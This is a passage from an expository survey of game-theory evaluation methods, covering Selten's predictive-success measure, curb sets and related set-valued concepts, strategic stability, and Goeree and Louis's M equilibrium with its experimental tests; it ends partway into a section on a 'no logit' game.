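Suppose twelve people each play a three-strategy game for fifteen rounds, and each person's choice frequencies are plotted as one dot in the triangle. One theory predicts that R will be the most common choice, then B, then Y. This region covers 1/6 of the triangle, and if it contains 8 of the 12 dots, the theory scores 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50. A second theory predicts that R will be more than six times as common as either of the others. Its region covers only 1/28 of the triangle, and if it contains 6 of the 12 dots, the theory scores 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. The first theory scores slightly higher, but if one more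 person's dot fell in the smaller region, the second would score 0.55 and overtake it, so twelve people are too few to decide between them.

Selten (1989), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1991, derived the formula from axioms. Ostrowski and Reichling (2010), in *Measures of Predictive Success for Rating Functions*, who adapt the approach to credit ratings, list six:

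- For a given area, a higher hit rate gives a higher score.
- For a given hit rate, a larger area gives a lower score.
- The score varies continuously with both.
- The differences in hit rate and area are enough to decide which of two theories is better.
- Predicting nothing and predicting everything have the same score.
- If the hit rate and area are weighted averages of those of two theories, the score is the same weighted average of their scores.

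The last axiom forces the score to have the form c + αr + βa. Predicting nothing then scores c, and predicting everything scores c + α + β. The fifth axiom makes these equal, so β = −α, and the score is c + α(r − a). The first axiom makes α positive. The choice of c and α then sets only the zero point and the unit, as with a temperature scale.

### Why subtract?

Dividing the hit rate by the area might seem more natural than subtracting the area, but it can favor a theory that is almost always wrong. Ostrowski and Reichling repeat Selten's example, in which one theory has a hit rate of 0.9 and an area of 0.1, and another has a hit rate of 0.01 and an area of 0.0001. Division gives them scores of 9 and 100, so the second theory wins despite being wrong 99 times in 100. Subtraction gives them 0.80 and about 0.01.

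Selten also asked which set would have the highest expected score if the true probabilities were known, and compared the formulas r − a, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a). Suppose four outcomes have probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5%.

| Set predicted | r | a | r − a | r/a | (r − a)/(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest outcome | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **2.00** | 0.33 |
| Likeliest two | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.30** | 1.60 | 0.60 |
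| Likeliest three | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.27 | **0.80** |

With division, the best set contains only the likeliest outcome, even though that prediction misses half the time. With the third formula, the best set leaves out only the least likely outcome. Subtraction falls between the two. Including an outcome raises the score whenever its probability is above average, which here means above 25%. This rule is sensible, though what counts as "above average" depends on which outcomes are treated as equal in size.

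### Measuring the space of outcomes

The area of a set depends on what a researcher counts as an outcome. If area is measured against all pairs of mixed strategies instead of a single triangle, 1/6 becomes 1/36 and 1/28 becomes 1/784. With the same hits in the twelve-person example, the scores change from 0.50 and 0.46 to 0.64 and 0.50. The smaller region now gains much less from being small, because both areas are close to zero. In games with many players or strategies, r − a is often close to the hit rate r.

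Even within one triangle, a region's size can be measured in several valid ways, each answering a different question. The region in which R is more than six times as common as either of the other strategies covers 1/28 of the triangle's area, or 3.6%. Someone who plays fifteen rounds can divide them among the three strategies in 136 ways, and six of these, or 4.4%, fall in the region. A player who picked strategies at random would end up there only about three times in 100,000.

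The score also treats all sets with zero area as equally precise. Suppose that level 0 randomises and every higher level chooses R. Mixtures of these levels lie on the line from the centre of the triangle to the R corner, and a line has zero area. But people who choose R in all fifteen rounds land exactly on the corner. If nine of twelve people do so and the other three miss the line, level-k scores 0.75, while a region that covers a third of the triangle and contains all twelve dots scores only 0.67. Level-k deserves credit for a precise prediction that was right for most people, but it would get the same score if it had predicted only the corner.

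A point prediction away from the corners can score zero however people play. In matching pennies, the Nash prediction is that each player chooses heads half the time, but nobody can choose heads in exactly half of fifteen rounds. A fair comparison with a set requires first widening the point into a region, such as the outcomes that a goodness-of-fit test would accept.

A related complaint is that the measure ignores how far a miss is from the predicted set. In *Comparing Theories*, Hey (1999) quotes Selten's own summary, "A hit is a hit and a miss is a miss", and doubts that everyone would agree. In his example, people choose between left and right ten times, and a theory allows only ten lefts or ten rights. Someone who chooses left once and right nine times seems much closer to the theory than someone who alternates, but both count as misses.

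### Scores that allow for distance

Likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data, distinguishes near misses from distant ones. But a set prediction gives no probabilities to the outcomes inside it, so it has no likelihood until the researcher adds assumptions. Researchers who use point predictions haven't agreed on one score either. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) lists five measures of error in common use, including error rate, negative log-likelihood and squared error, and proposes axioms for choosing among them.

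Drew Fudenberg, Annie Liang and co-authors have proposed two measures that separate a model's fit from its flexibility. Completeness is how much of the possible improvement over a naive baseline a model achieves. If the baseline has an average error of 0.20, the best possible prediction 0.10 and the model 0.12, the model is 80% complete. To measure restrictiveness, the researcher generates many hypothetical patterns of behaviour and checks how well the model can fit them. A model that fits nearly all of them isn't restrictive, so its success with real data is only weak evidence for it.

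In the running game, a level-k model with freely chosen levels fits any share of A, so its restrictiveness is zero. If the invented shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the closest regular QRE misses them by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.25 for a baseline that always predicts one half, so the restrictiveness of regular QRE is 0.18/0.25, or 0.72. This measure accounts for distance and works for points, curves and regions. It still depends on which invented data the researcher considers plausible, much as Selten's area depends on the space of outcomes.

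Economists who study consumers have a similar problem, because some tests of rational choice are so lenient that almost any purchases pass. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, applied Selten's measure to household data and found that it could radically change conclusions about how well the theory performs.

### Predicting the direction of change

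The main argument against predicting a set is that it can fail to predict how behaviour changes when the game changes (comparative statics). If the prize of 2 in the running game rises to 9, logit QRE with λ = 1 predicts that the share of A will rise from 57% to 78%. It predicts a rise for every other positive λ too, as long as λ is the same in both games. The region of regular QRE only widens, as its upper limit moves to 9/10. If the share of A fell from 60% to 55%, the region would contain the observed share in both games, though the fall would surprise most economists.

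Goeree and García-Pola call this a "knee-jerk" objection. The logit rule is one of many possible response rules, and a theorist can likewise pick a single rule from those a set-valued theory allows. For instance, suppose that players choose the worse strategy ε times as often as the better one, and may use any mixture within those limits if the two earn the same. The share of A can then be calculated by hand, as the smaller of 1/(1 + ε) and the Nash share. With ε = 1/4, the model predicts that this share rises from 67% to 80% when the prize goes up.

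The reply only partly works. With ε = 0.6, the same model predicts 62.5% in both games because it considers only which strategy is better, whereas the logit rule also responds to how much better it is. Choosing a slice also brings back the freedom that set-valued theories were supposed to remove. Goeree and Louis, who use a similar one-parameter model, say they chose their version for its link to the refinement literature and doubt that it fits best.

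Haile and colleagues show how to test the direction of change without choosing a slice. They assume only that the disturbances have the same distribution in both games. If A's payoff advantage over B, calculated from how people actually played, is larger in the second game, A's share can't be smaller there. In the example where A's share falls from 60% to 55%, its advantage rises from 0.2 to 3.5, so the test rejects every QRE that keeps that distribution unchanged, logit or not.

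The assumption of unchanged noise may be too strong, since people might be more careful, or more excited, when the stakes are higher. Haile and colleagues cite several studies in which a fixed distribution of disturbances did poorly across games, and many researchers estimate a new λ for each game. The logit model then loses its advantage in comparative statics, because it too can fit a fall from 60% to 55%.

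## Which sets of strategies have refinement theorists proposed?

Theories called set-valued predict different kinds of sets. Some predict a region of choice probabilities, such as the range from 1/2 to 2/3 for strategy A. Some only list pure strategies, such as A and B. Others collect Nash equilibria, each of which is a full prediction of how everybody plays. If the true share of A is 60%, it fits the range and the list but no set of symmetric Nash equilibria, because in the only symmetric equilibrium of the running example, players choose A with probability 2/3.

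### Lists of pure strategies

Rationalizability, which Bernheim and Pearce proposed separately in 1984, gives the most permissive set. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that gives weight only to rationalizable strategies. In the running example, A is a best reply to B and B is a best reply to A, so both are rationalizable.

Basu and Weibull's 1991 paper, *Strategy Subsets Closed Under Rational Behavior*, introduced curb sets, whose name abbreviates the title. A curb set is a list of strategies for each player. Whatever a player believes about the others, as long as the belief gives weight only to strategies on their lists, all of the player's best replies must be on the player's own list. The interesting curb sets are the minimal ones, which contain no smaller curb set. Basu and Weibull used this game:

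| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |

All six strategies are rationalizable, but the game has two minimal curb sets. One contains only T and L, and the other contains M and B for Row and C and R for Column. Players who expect each other to stay within one of these sets have no reason to leave it. Milchtaich's *Polyequilibrium* describes the difference as whether a strategy's inclusion must be justified, as in rationalizability, or its exclusion, as in a curb set.

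*Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets* (Benisch, Davis and Sandholm, 2014) gives methods for finding these sets in two-player games, with running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The smallest curb set is sometimes the whole game, as in matching pennies, so it rules out no strategies. The running example has two small curb sets, (A, B) and (B, A), but participants without separate roles can't coordinate on either. The only curb set that treats both players alike contains every strategy.

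### Blocks and conventions

A curb set must contain every best reply to any belief about play within the set, however odd the belief. Myerson and Weibull (2014), in *Tenable strategy blocks and settled equilibria*, think this is too demanding. One of their examples replaces an outcome with a payoff of zero in a simple coordination game with a round of matching pennies, which also has an expected payoff of zero. Each minimal curb set had one strategy per player before the change, but afterwards the only curb set is the entire game.

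"Tenable Strategy Blocks and Settled Equilibria" (Myerson and Weibull, 2015) models a large population for each role in a game. Nearly everyone considers only a conventional "block" of strategies, while a small minority considers other sets of strategies. Everyone picks the best strategy among those they consider, given how the whole population plays. The block is coarsely tenable if, when the minority is small enough, no strategy outside the block does better than the best one inside. A settled equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that uses only strategies from a minimal tenable block.

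Wikman (2022), in *Nash blocks*, offers a test that needs no population. Restrict the players to the block, find the Nash equilibria of this smaller game, and check that all best replies to them in the full game lie in the block. Every curb set is a Nash block and every Nash block is coarsely tenable, but the converses fail. In this game of Wikman's, curb sets and tenable blocks give different answers:

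| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | −3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the block where Row uses U or M and Column uses L or C, the best replies run in a circle. Row's best reply to L is U, Column's to U is C, Row's to C is M, and Column's to M is L. The game restricted to this block therefore has only a mixed equilibrium, in which Row plays U with probability 1/4, Column plays L with probability 1/2, and all four strategies earn 2.5. Outside the block, B would earn (5 − 3)/2 = 1 and R would earn 0. The block passes Wikman's test easily, so it is also coarsely tenable.

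It isn't a curb set. If Row believes that Column will play L with probability above 0.8, Row's best reply is B, so B must be added to Row's list. Column's best reply to B is R, so R must be added too, and the set then contains every strategy in the game. The only minimal curb set consists of B and R, a strict equilibrium in which each player earns 1.

Someone who relied on curb sets would thus predict B and R. Myerson and Weibull's theory allows both that convention and the block worth 2.5 to each player. Which prediction is better depends on how far play moves from the mixed equilibrium. Because best replies cycle, a small group of participants might well push the share of L above 80% at some point, and some of them would then try B.

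Myerson and Weibull also define finely tenable blocks, for which people outside the convention are much more likely to consider many strategies than few. Suppose Row can stay out and earn 2, or enter and try to meet Column at one of two places. If they meet at the first, Row earns 3 and Column earns 1. If they meet at the second, Row earns 1 and Column earns 3. If they miss each other, both earn nothing. The convention that Row stays out because Column would go to the second place isn't coarsely tenable, because the few unconventional Row players might all consider only the first place, and Column should then go there. But a Row player who considers both places would choose the second, expecting Column to be there. If such players far outnumber those who consider only the first place, Column has no reason to change, and the convention is finely tenable. This disagreement depends on ties in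 the payoffs, and the two definitions coincide in almost all matrix games.

### Why a solution might have to be a set of equilibria

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed sets for different reasons in 1986. They wanted a solution that never relies on weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They also wanted it to survive when such strategies are deleted from the game. The game below extends a small example of theirs that Govindan and Wilson (2025) repeat in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*.

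| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row should play Top, which leaves Column indifferent between Left and Right. If we delete Bottom, Left is never worse for Column than Right and is better against Middle, so the solution should be (Top, Left). If we delete Middle instead, the same argument gives (Top, Right). Row has no reason to play Middle or Bottom, so deleting either one should not change the solution. A solution of the full game that is consistent with both deletions must therefore contain both equilibria.

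Kohlberg and Mertens called their solution strategic stability. A stable set is a minimal set of equilibria such that, however the players tremble, the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. A perfect equilibrium has to survive only one sequence of trembles. In the example, Left is the better reply if Row slips to Middle more often than to Bottom, and Right is better if Row slips to Bottom more often. Neither equilibrium is therefore stable alone, but the two together form a stable set.

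Their definition had flaws, such as allowing a stable set to leave out every equilibrium that backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first, would select. Mertens later fixed this with a more demanding definition from topology. Govindan and Wilson derive the predictions of that version from three axioms. Every solution must contain an equilibrium consistent with backward induction, and adding irrelevant strategies or players must leave the solutions unchanged. They prove that in almost every game with a sequence of moves, any theory that satisfies these axioms selects only outcomes of stable sets. This extends their earlier two-player result to any finite number of players.

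The theorem gives strategic stability a better justification, because the two axioms about irrelevant additions don't involve trembles. They are based on the principle that the presentation of a game shouldn't affect how people play it, which is sensible for ideal players, though real players may not follow it. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, cite an experiment by Huck and Mueller in which one player could burn money before a game like the meeting-place game. Participants behaved as the theory predicted when they saw the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they saw it as a table.

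### Allowing second-best replies

Stable sets contain only Nash equilibria, so they can't explain behaviour that isn't close to one. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) instead relax the requirement that every player choose a best reply. They assign each player a whole number k and call a combination of pure strategies a satisficing equilibrium if every player's strategy is among their k best replies to the others' strategies. If k = 1 for every player, this is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Raising k can add combinations but can't remove any.

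They illustrate it with a game by Arad and Rubinstein, in which two people each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. Anyone who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by undercutting the other or going back to 20. With k = 2 for both players, the prediction is that both ask for 20 or that one asks for 20 and the other for 19, which covers 3 of the 100 possible pairs. The prediction grows to 8 pairs with k = 3 and to 15 with k = 4. All ten requests are rationalizable, but the participants in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment mostly asked for high amounts.

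Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that the data are consistent with the symmetric Nash equilibrium and logit QRE as well as with satisficing equilibrium. They designed another game in which the theories make different predictions. Two brothers each write down a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, the brother with the smaller one receives it plus 12 and the other receives his own number. If they match, each receives double that number. Satisficing equilibrium with k = 2 predicts that both write 10, whereas Nash equilibrium and logit QRE predict low numbers or a wide spread. Pradelski and Tarbush report no data for this game.

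Pradelski and Tarbush's theory also doesn't specify k. A pure Nash equilibrium exists in only about 63% of games, but relaxing the requirement so that a single player may use a second-best reply ensures existence in nearly all games with many players. A researcher who picks k after seeing the data has the same kind of freedom as one who picks λ, and when each player has two strategies, k = 2 already allows every outcome. Pradelski and Tarbush measure precision as Selten did, so readers can at least see how much a larger k reduces it.

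### Testing a list against choices

A list of strategies is both too lenient and too strict as a prediction of laboratory data. If B and Y are on the list and R is not, the prediction fits equally well whether 99% of choices are B or 99% are Y, but a single choice of R refutes it. If one choice in a hundred is a slip, 120 choices will include no slips only 30% of the time, so even a theory that was right about everyone's intentions would usually fail. The researcher therefore has to add an error rate, which is a free parameter. Allowing up to 10% of choices to be R turns the prediction from one side of the triangle of choice probabilities, which has no area, into a strip that covers 19% of the triangle.

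No published experiment seems to have tested curb sets, tenable blocks or Nash blocks directly in a matrix game without communication. Goeree and Louis ran one of Kohlberg and Mertens's games in the laboratory, but to test M equilibrium. The closest test is by Blume, Kriss and Weber, who had 250 people, in groups of ten, play 40 rounds of a game with a safe and a risky action, with random rematching. If both players chose the risky action, each earned 200 points more than if both played safe, but the risky action was worth choosing only if the partner was at least 80% likely to choose it too. In most conditions, players could first send a message naming an action, sometimes at a cost.

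When a message costs less than 200 points, results by Hurkens imply that in the only minimal curb set players send no message and take the risky action. If everyone silently plays safe, planning to answer a message with the risky action doesn't lower a player's payoff, because nobody sends one. That plan is therefore a best reply, and any closed set containing silent safe play must include it. But if others have that plan, a player earns more by sending a message and taking the risky action, so silent safe play can't form a closed set. Silent risky play can, because sending a message would only lower a player's payoff. The argument fails at a cost of 300 points because the gain from sending a message is then always less than its cost.

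| Condition | Participants | Sent the "risky" message | Chose the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | – | 42% |
| Free messages | 30 | 89% | 87% |
| Cost of 10 | 70 | 24% | 83% |
| Cost of 100 | 70 | 11% | 76% |
| Cost of 300 | 50 | 5% | 28% |

Blume and colleagues found the predicted pattern from the first round onwards. At costs of 10 and 100, most people sent no message and took the risk, which Blume and colleagues say neither level-k nor QRE can explain. However, the experiment is a limited test of curb sets. Taken literally, the prediction failed, because about a quarter of choices at a cost of 10 were to send a message. A version of Kohlberg and Mertens's approach makes the same prediction, so the data can't separate the two theories. Without messages, safe play and risky play are each a minimal curb set, so the low figure in the first row isn't evidence for the concept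 either.

*The effects of costless pre-play communication* (Blume and Ortmann, 2007) provides weaker support. In its experiment, 252 people played coordination games in groups of nine, and free messages helped the groups reach the best equilibrium. A curb-set result by Hurkens predicts this, but it assumes that messages have tiny costs, and several other theories predict the same outcome.

The results are much less favourable in the three-strategy game described earlier, where participants chose B 88% of the time and Y only 6%, though Goeree and García-Pola didn't design that game to test blocks. B ties with R as a best reply to R, and Y ties with B as a best reply to B, so every curb set that contains R or B must also contain Y. Y is the only best reply to itself, so the only minimal curb set is Y alone. Tenable and Nash blocks give the same prediction, because each must contain a proper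 equilibrium and (Y, Y) is the only one. The other 94% of choices fall outside this prediction, far more than any reasonable error rate would allow.

Myerson and Weibull could answer that conventions take time to form and that these participants had at most fifteen rounds. But B earned as much as Y, so more experience would not obviously have moved anyone from B to Y. Voorneveld's prep set is a weaker concept because it must contain at least one best reply to each belief, rather than all of them. It allows B alone, R alone or Y alone, so it gives no reason to expect B in particular.

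## What does M equilibrium predict, and how did it fare in the laboratory?

M equilibrium allows any strategy to appear in the data but requires better strategies to appear more often than worse ones. Curb sets and their relatives restrict which strategies people use, but not how often they use them. Goeree and Louis sought the weakest assumptions that an experiment could still contradict, and they chose two.

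### Two conditions on choices and beliefs

Let xᵢ(a) be the probability that player i chooses strategy a, x₋ᵢ the actual choice probabilities of the other players, and ωᵢ player i's belief about them. The first condition is monotonicity. Regular QRE has it too, but here the payoffs depend on a belief that may be wrong:

uᵢ(a, ωᵢ) < uᵢ(a′, ωᵢ) implies xᵢ(a) < xᵢ(a′).

The second condition, consequential unbiasedness, limits how wrong the belief may be:

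uᵢ(a, ωᵢ) < uᵢ(a′, ωᵢ) if and only if uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) < uᵢ(a′, x₋ᵢ).

M equilibrium allows players to misjudge what others do, as long as the error doesn't change the ranking of their own options. In a prisoner's dilemma, any belief meets this condition, because defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does.

An M equilibrium consists of a set of choices and a set of beliefs. Any choice from the first set and any belief from the second together satisfy both conditions, and neither set can be enlarged. Goeree and Louis then add the sets' boundaries, which brings in pure strategies. The definition has no free parameter.

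In the running example, the choice set for symmetric play puts the probability of A between 1/2 and 2/3, the same range as regular QRE and for the same reasons. The belief set is much wider, from 0 to 2/3. A player who expects nobody to play A and one who expects 60% to play it both conclude that A is better, and neither has a reason to reconsider.

Goeree, Holt and colleagues had already proposed in *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium* (2019) that choice probabilities should have the same ranking as expected payoffs. M equilibrium adds a separate set of beliefs.

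### Building the sets

Goeree and Louis illustrate the construction with an asymmetric game of chicken:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 10 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability that Column plays A, and q the probability that Row does. Row earns 6(1 − p) from A and 2 − p from B, so Row is indifferent at p = 4/5 and prefers A when p is lower. Column earns 10(1 − q) from A and 2 − q from B, so Column is indifferent at q = 8/9 and prefers A when q is lower.

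The pairs (p, q) form a square. The lines p = 1/2 and q = 1/2 divide it into four quadrants according to which strategy each player uses more often. The lines p = 4/5 and q = 8/9 divide it into four rectangles according to which strategy gives each player the higher payoff. A choice set is the overlap between a quadrant and its matching rectangle.

| More frequent strategy | p | q | Share of all choices | Share of all beliefs |
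|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for both | 1/2 to 4/5 | 1/2 to 8/9 | 11.7% | 71.1% |
| A for Row, B for Column | 0 to 1/2 | 8/9 to 1 | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| B for Row, A for Column | 4/5 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 | 10.0% | 17.8% |

The fourth combination is empty. Both players would have to use B more than half the time, but B pays Row more only if Column plays A more than four fifths of the time. The three sets together cover 49/180 of the square, or 27%. Each contains one of the game's Nash equilibria, with the mixed one at a corner of the first set. (There are also sets with no area, in which a player is exactly indifferent. They lie along the edges of the others and add no predictions.)

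With three strategies, the same method applies to the six possible rankings, each of which covers a sixth of the choice simplex. In the earlier game where (R, R), (B, B) and (Y, Y) are all Nash equilibria but only (Y, Y) is proper, B always has a higher payoff than R, and Y has a higher payoff than B when Y is chosen more often than R. The only ranking of choice frequencies that matches the payoff ranking it produces is therefore Y, then B, then R. M equilibrium predicts the whole sixth of the simplex with that ranking, and it rules out (B, B) for the same reason that Myerson did.

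### The link with QRE and proper equilibrium

Older theories already allow the choices in M equilibrium's choice sets. Goeree and Louis prove that, for almost every combination of choices that gives all strategies some probability, three statements are equivalent: it belongs to an M choice set, it is a regular QRE for some response rule, and it is an ε-proper equilibrium for some ε below 1. The equivalence with ε-proper equilibrium is less surprising than it sounds, because when ε is close to 1, Myerson's inequality requires only that worse strategies be played less often than better ones.

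One direction of the QRE result is immediate. As *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) also points out, regular response rules use every strategy and rank them by payoff, so their equilibria must do so as well. For the other direction, take any point inside a choice set and plot each strategy's probability against its expected payoff. The two rankings agree, so a rising curve h passes through all the plotted points. The rule

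P(a) = h(u(a)) / Σ h(u(b))

is then a regular response rule, and the chosen point is a QRE under it.

Ties are the main exception. If an experimenter adds an exact copy of B to the running game, regular QRE requires players to use B and its copy equally often. M equilibrium places no restriction on strategies with equal payoffs, so its choice set is larger. Smith (2025) explains in *To QRE or not to QRE?* that the published theorem therefore matches regular QRE only to "colourable" sets, in which strategies have equal probabilities whenever their payoffs tie. This distinction does not arise in games without such built-in ties.

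The construction also allows a different curve h for each game, so a player whose choices lie inside the M sets of two games may use a different response rule in each.

Because of this equivalence, M equilibrium shares QRE's failures as well as its successes. In the three-strategy game where participants chose B 88% of the time, no regular QRE allows B to be the most common choice, and the observed average lies outside every M choice set too. Allowing wrong beliefs doesn't fix this, because consequential unbiasedness still ties the ranking of payoffs to what others actually do.

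Every proper equilibrium belongs to some choice set, but the sets are not a filter that only proper equilibria pass. Smith finds that the Nash equilibria left out of the sets in two-player, two-strategy games are all improper, though some improper ones remain. Selten's chain-store game shows both cases. One choice set has the Entrant mostly entering and the Incumbent fighting less than a third of the time. A second has the Entrant mostly staying out and the Incumbent fighting between a third and half of the time. Its boundary includes some of the equilibria that Selten's refinement was meant to remove, while those with more frequent fighting drop out. (Goeree and Louis also derive a refinement from the sets, profect equilibrium, which is stricter than perfect equilibrium and looser than proper equilibrium.)

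### How much the sets exclude

A player with K strategies can rank them in K! ways, which is 2 for two strategies, 6 for three and 24 for four. Each ranking takes up an equal share of that player's choice simplex. In games without built-in ties, an M choice set assigns one ranking to each player, so its share of all outcomes is at most

1 / (K₁! × K₂! × … × Kₙ!).

Together, the choice sets cover at most 1/maxᵢ(Kᵢ!) of the space of possible choice profiles, where Kᵢ is the number of strategies available to player i. For any fixed choices by the others, the player with the most strategies has one payoff ranking, which leaves only one of the Kᵢ! pieces of that player's choice space.

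With two players and two strategies each, the limits are 1/4 for a single set and 1/2 for all sets combined. With three strategies each, they are 1/36 and 1/6. Adding a third player with three strategies lowers the first limit to below half a percent and leaves the second at 1/6. Goeree and Louis conclude that M equilibrium, and with it regular QRE, is falsifiable even though the researcher can choose from infinitely many response rules.

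The limit on the total size of the M choice sets is less reassuring for the symmetric games used in the laboratory. Suppose two players choose among R, B and Y, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each strategy's expected payoff equals its share of other people's choices, so the ranking by payoff always agrees with the ranking by frequency. Six M choice sets then fill the entire triangle of mixed strategies. They cover only 1/6 of all pairs of mixed strategies, as the theorem allows, but an experimenter who pairs people at random and plots their average choices in the triangle could never refute the theory with this game.

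### Mu equilibrium, a version with one parameter

Goeree and Louis add mu equilibrium (written μ) to get a likelihood they can compare with logit QRE's. It is a relative of the one-parameter rule described earlier. Players choose their second-best strategy ε times as often as their best, and their third-best ε times as often as their second-best. With ε = 0.4, the three shares are 64%, 26% and 10%. If two strategies tie, players may use any mixture of the two possible orders. Players make no mistakes at ε = 0 and ignore payoffs at ε = 1.

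In the game of chicken, both players choose A with probability 1/(1 + ε) when ε is above 1/4. If they still did so when ε is below 1/4, Column would play A more than four fifths of the time and B would be Row's better strategy, so the equilibrium changes to Column mostly playing A and Row mostly playing B. When ε is below 1/8, the game has two more equilibria. If Row and Column can have different values of ε, mu equilibria fill all three M choice sets.

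A researcher can calculate these equilibria by hand, which is rarely possible for logit QRE. In the three-strategy games below, logit QRE has a single solution for each λ, but one value of ε can be compatible with several mu equilibria.

### Five versions of matching pennies

The first experiment used this game and four variations on it:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 20, 10 | 10, 60 |
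| **Row plays B** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

The second version adds 40 to Row's payoffs whenever Column plays A. The third also adds 40 to Column's payoffs whenever Row plays A, the fourth does the same when Row plays B, and the fifth adds 40 to Row's payoffs when Column plays B. None of these bonuses depends on the choice of the player who receives it, so the payoff difference between a player's two options never changes. In the Nash equilibrium of all five games, Column plays A half the time and Row plays it one time in six. Logit QRE's predictions are also the same in all five games, as are those of level-k.

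*Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium*, by Goeree and Louis, reports that average choices differed significantly at the 5% level in seven of the ten pairs of games. All five averages fell within the single M choice set, where Row plays A between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time and Column plays it less than half the time. This set covers one sixth of the square of possible choice probabilities.

This is a success for a theory without parameters, but Goeree and Louis claim more for it than the data can support. They present the experiment as a test of comparative statics that logit QRE and level-k fail and M equilibrium passes. But M equilibrium has the same choice set in all five games, so it allows the averages to differ without predicting that they will, or in which direction.

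They also list QRE among the theories that the results contradict. But by their theorem, some regular QRE reproduces nearly any average inside the M set, so the choices can only be evidence against particular response rules. Logit choice probabilities depend only on payoff differences, so in Smith's example they are the same for a choice between 10 and 5 as for a choice between 30 and 25. A rule that makes probabilities proportional to payoffs would give the better option 67% in the first case and 55% in the second, so it could predict different play across the five games. Estimates in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* also strongly reject the logit rule in another matching-pennies experiment. An experimenter needs data on beliefs to distinguish M equilibrium from regular QRE as a whole.

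### Two games with one Nash equilibrium and four M equilibria

The next two games, DS1 and DS2, are symmetric and have three strategies. Each cell lists a player's own payoff in DS1, then in DS2.

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 80 / 75 | 30 / 5 | 20 / 190 |
| **B** | 160 / 155 | 30 / 5 | 10 / 180 |
| **Y** | 10 / 5 | 40 / 15 | 30 / 200 |

The two versions again differ only by a constant in each column. A suitable mixture of B and Y always beats R, and once R is eliminated, Y always beats B. (Y, Y) is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and players can find it by eliminating inferior strategies.

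R pays more than Y when others choose R more than one time in eight, and more than B only when Y is more than eight times as common as R. Working through the six rankings leaves four M equilibrium choice sets, covering about 15%, 3%, 1.5% and 1% of the triangle. In the largest, B is the most common choice, followed by R and then Y, and 77% of all possible beliefs support it. The set that contains the Nash equilibrium is the smallest, and 11% of beliefs support it.

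In DS1, average choices and average beliefs both fell in the largest set, as one would expect if the theory's best-supported set attracts the most play. Predictions based on Nash equilibrium were badly wrong.

M equilibrium fared less well in DS2. In a 2018 version of their paper, Goeree and Louis report that average choices fell outside every M choice set. They attribute this to participants failing to coordinate on one of the four equilibria. In DS1, Y pays at most 40 and B up to 160, which draws attention to B. In DS2 every strategy can pay 180 or more, so nothing stands out. That may well be how people saw the two games, but the explanation depends on payoff levels, and M equilibrium uses only payoff differences.

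An algorithm that does not use the theory sorted the stated beliefs in each game into seven clusters, and the choices that went with each cluster were averaged. In DS2, the average choices of five of the seven clusters lay in or very close to the M equilibrium choice set that matched their beliefs. The average choices of one cluster roughly matched the M equilibrium that contains the Nash equilibrium.

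The clusters show that people acted sensibly given what they expected, but they don't support the theory's second condition, consequential unbiasedness. Participants met a new opponent each round, so they all faced roughly the same mixture of choices, and against that mixture the three strategies have only one ranking by payoff. If beliefs in different clusters imply different rankings, at most one of those rankings can be correct, and participants whose beliefs imply any other ranking violate consequential unbiasedness.

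Goeree and Louis offer a second fix, which replaces monetary payoffs with social preferences in a form that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed. Players who earn more than their opponent value the outcome at two thirds of their own payoff plus one third of the opponent's. Players who earn less value it at 8/7 of their own payoff minus 1/7 of the opponent's. With these weights, the beliefs and choices of every cluster match in both games.

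The fit is impressive, but it depends on two extra parameters that Goeree and Louis applied after seeing the data and did not test on other games. The new preferences also change the game they set out to explain. In DS2, a player whose opponent chooses B earns 5 points from B and 15 from Y, but Y gives the opponent 180. Under the new preferences, B is worth 5 and Y about −9, so (B, B) also becomes a Nash equilibrium. DS2 is then no longer an example of a game with a unique Nash equilibrium and several M equilibria.

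### A region that logit QRE can't enter

The "no logit" game has these payoffs:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| **B** | 500 | 40 | 0 |
| **Y** | 50 | 61 | 30 |

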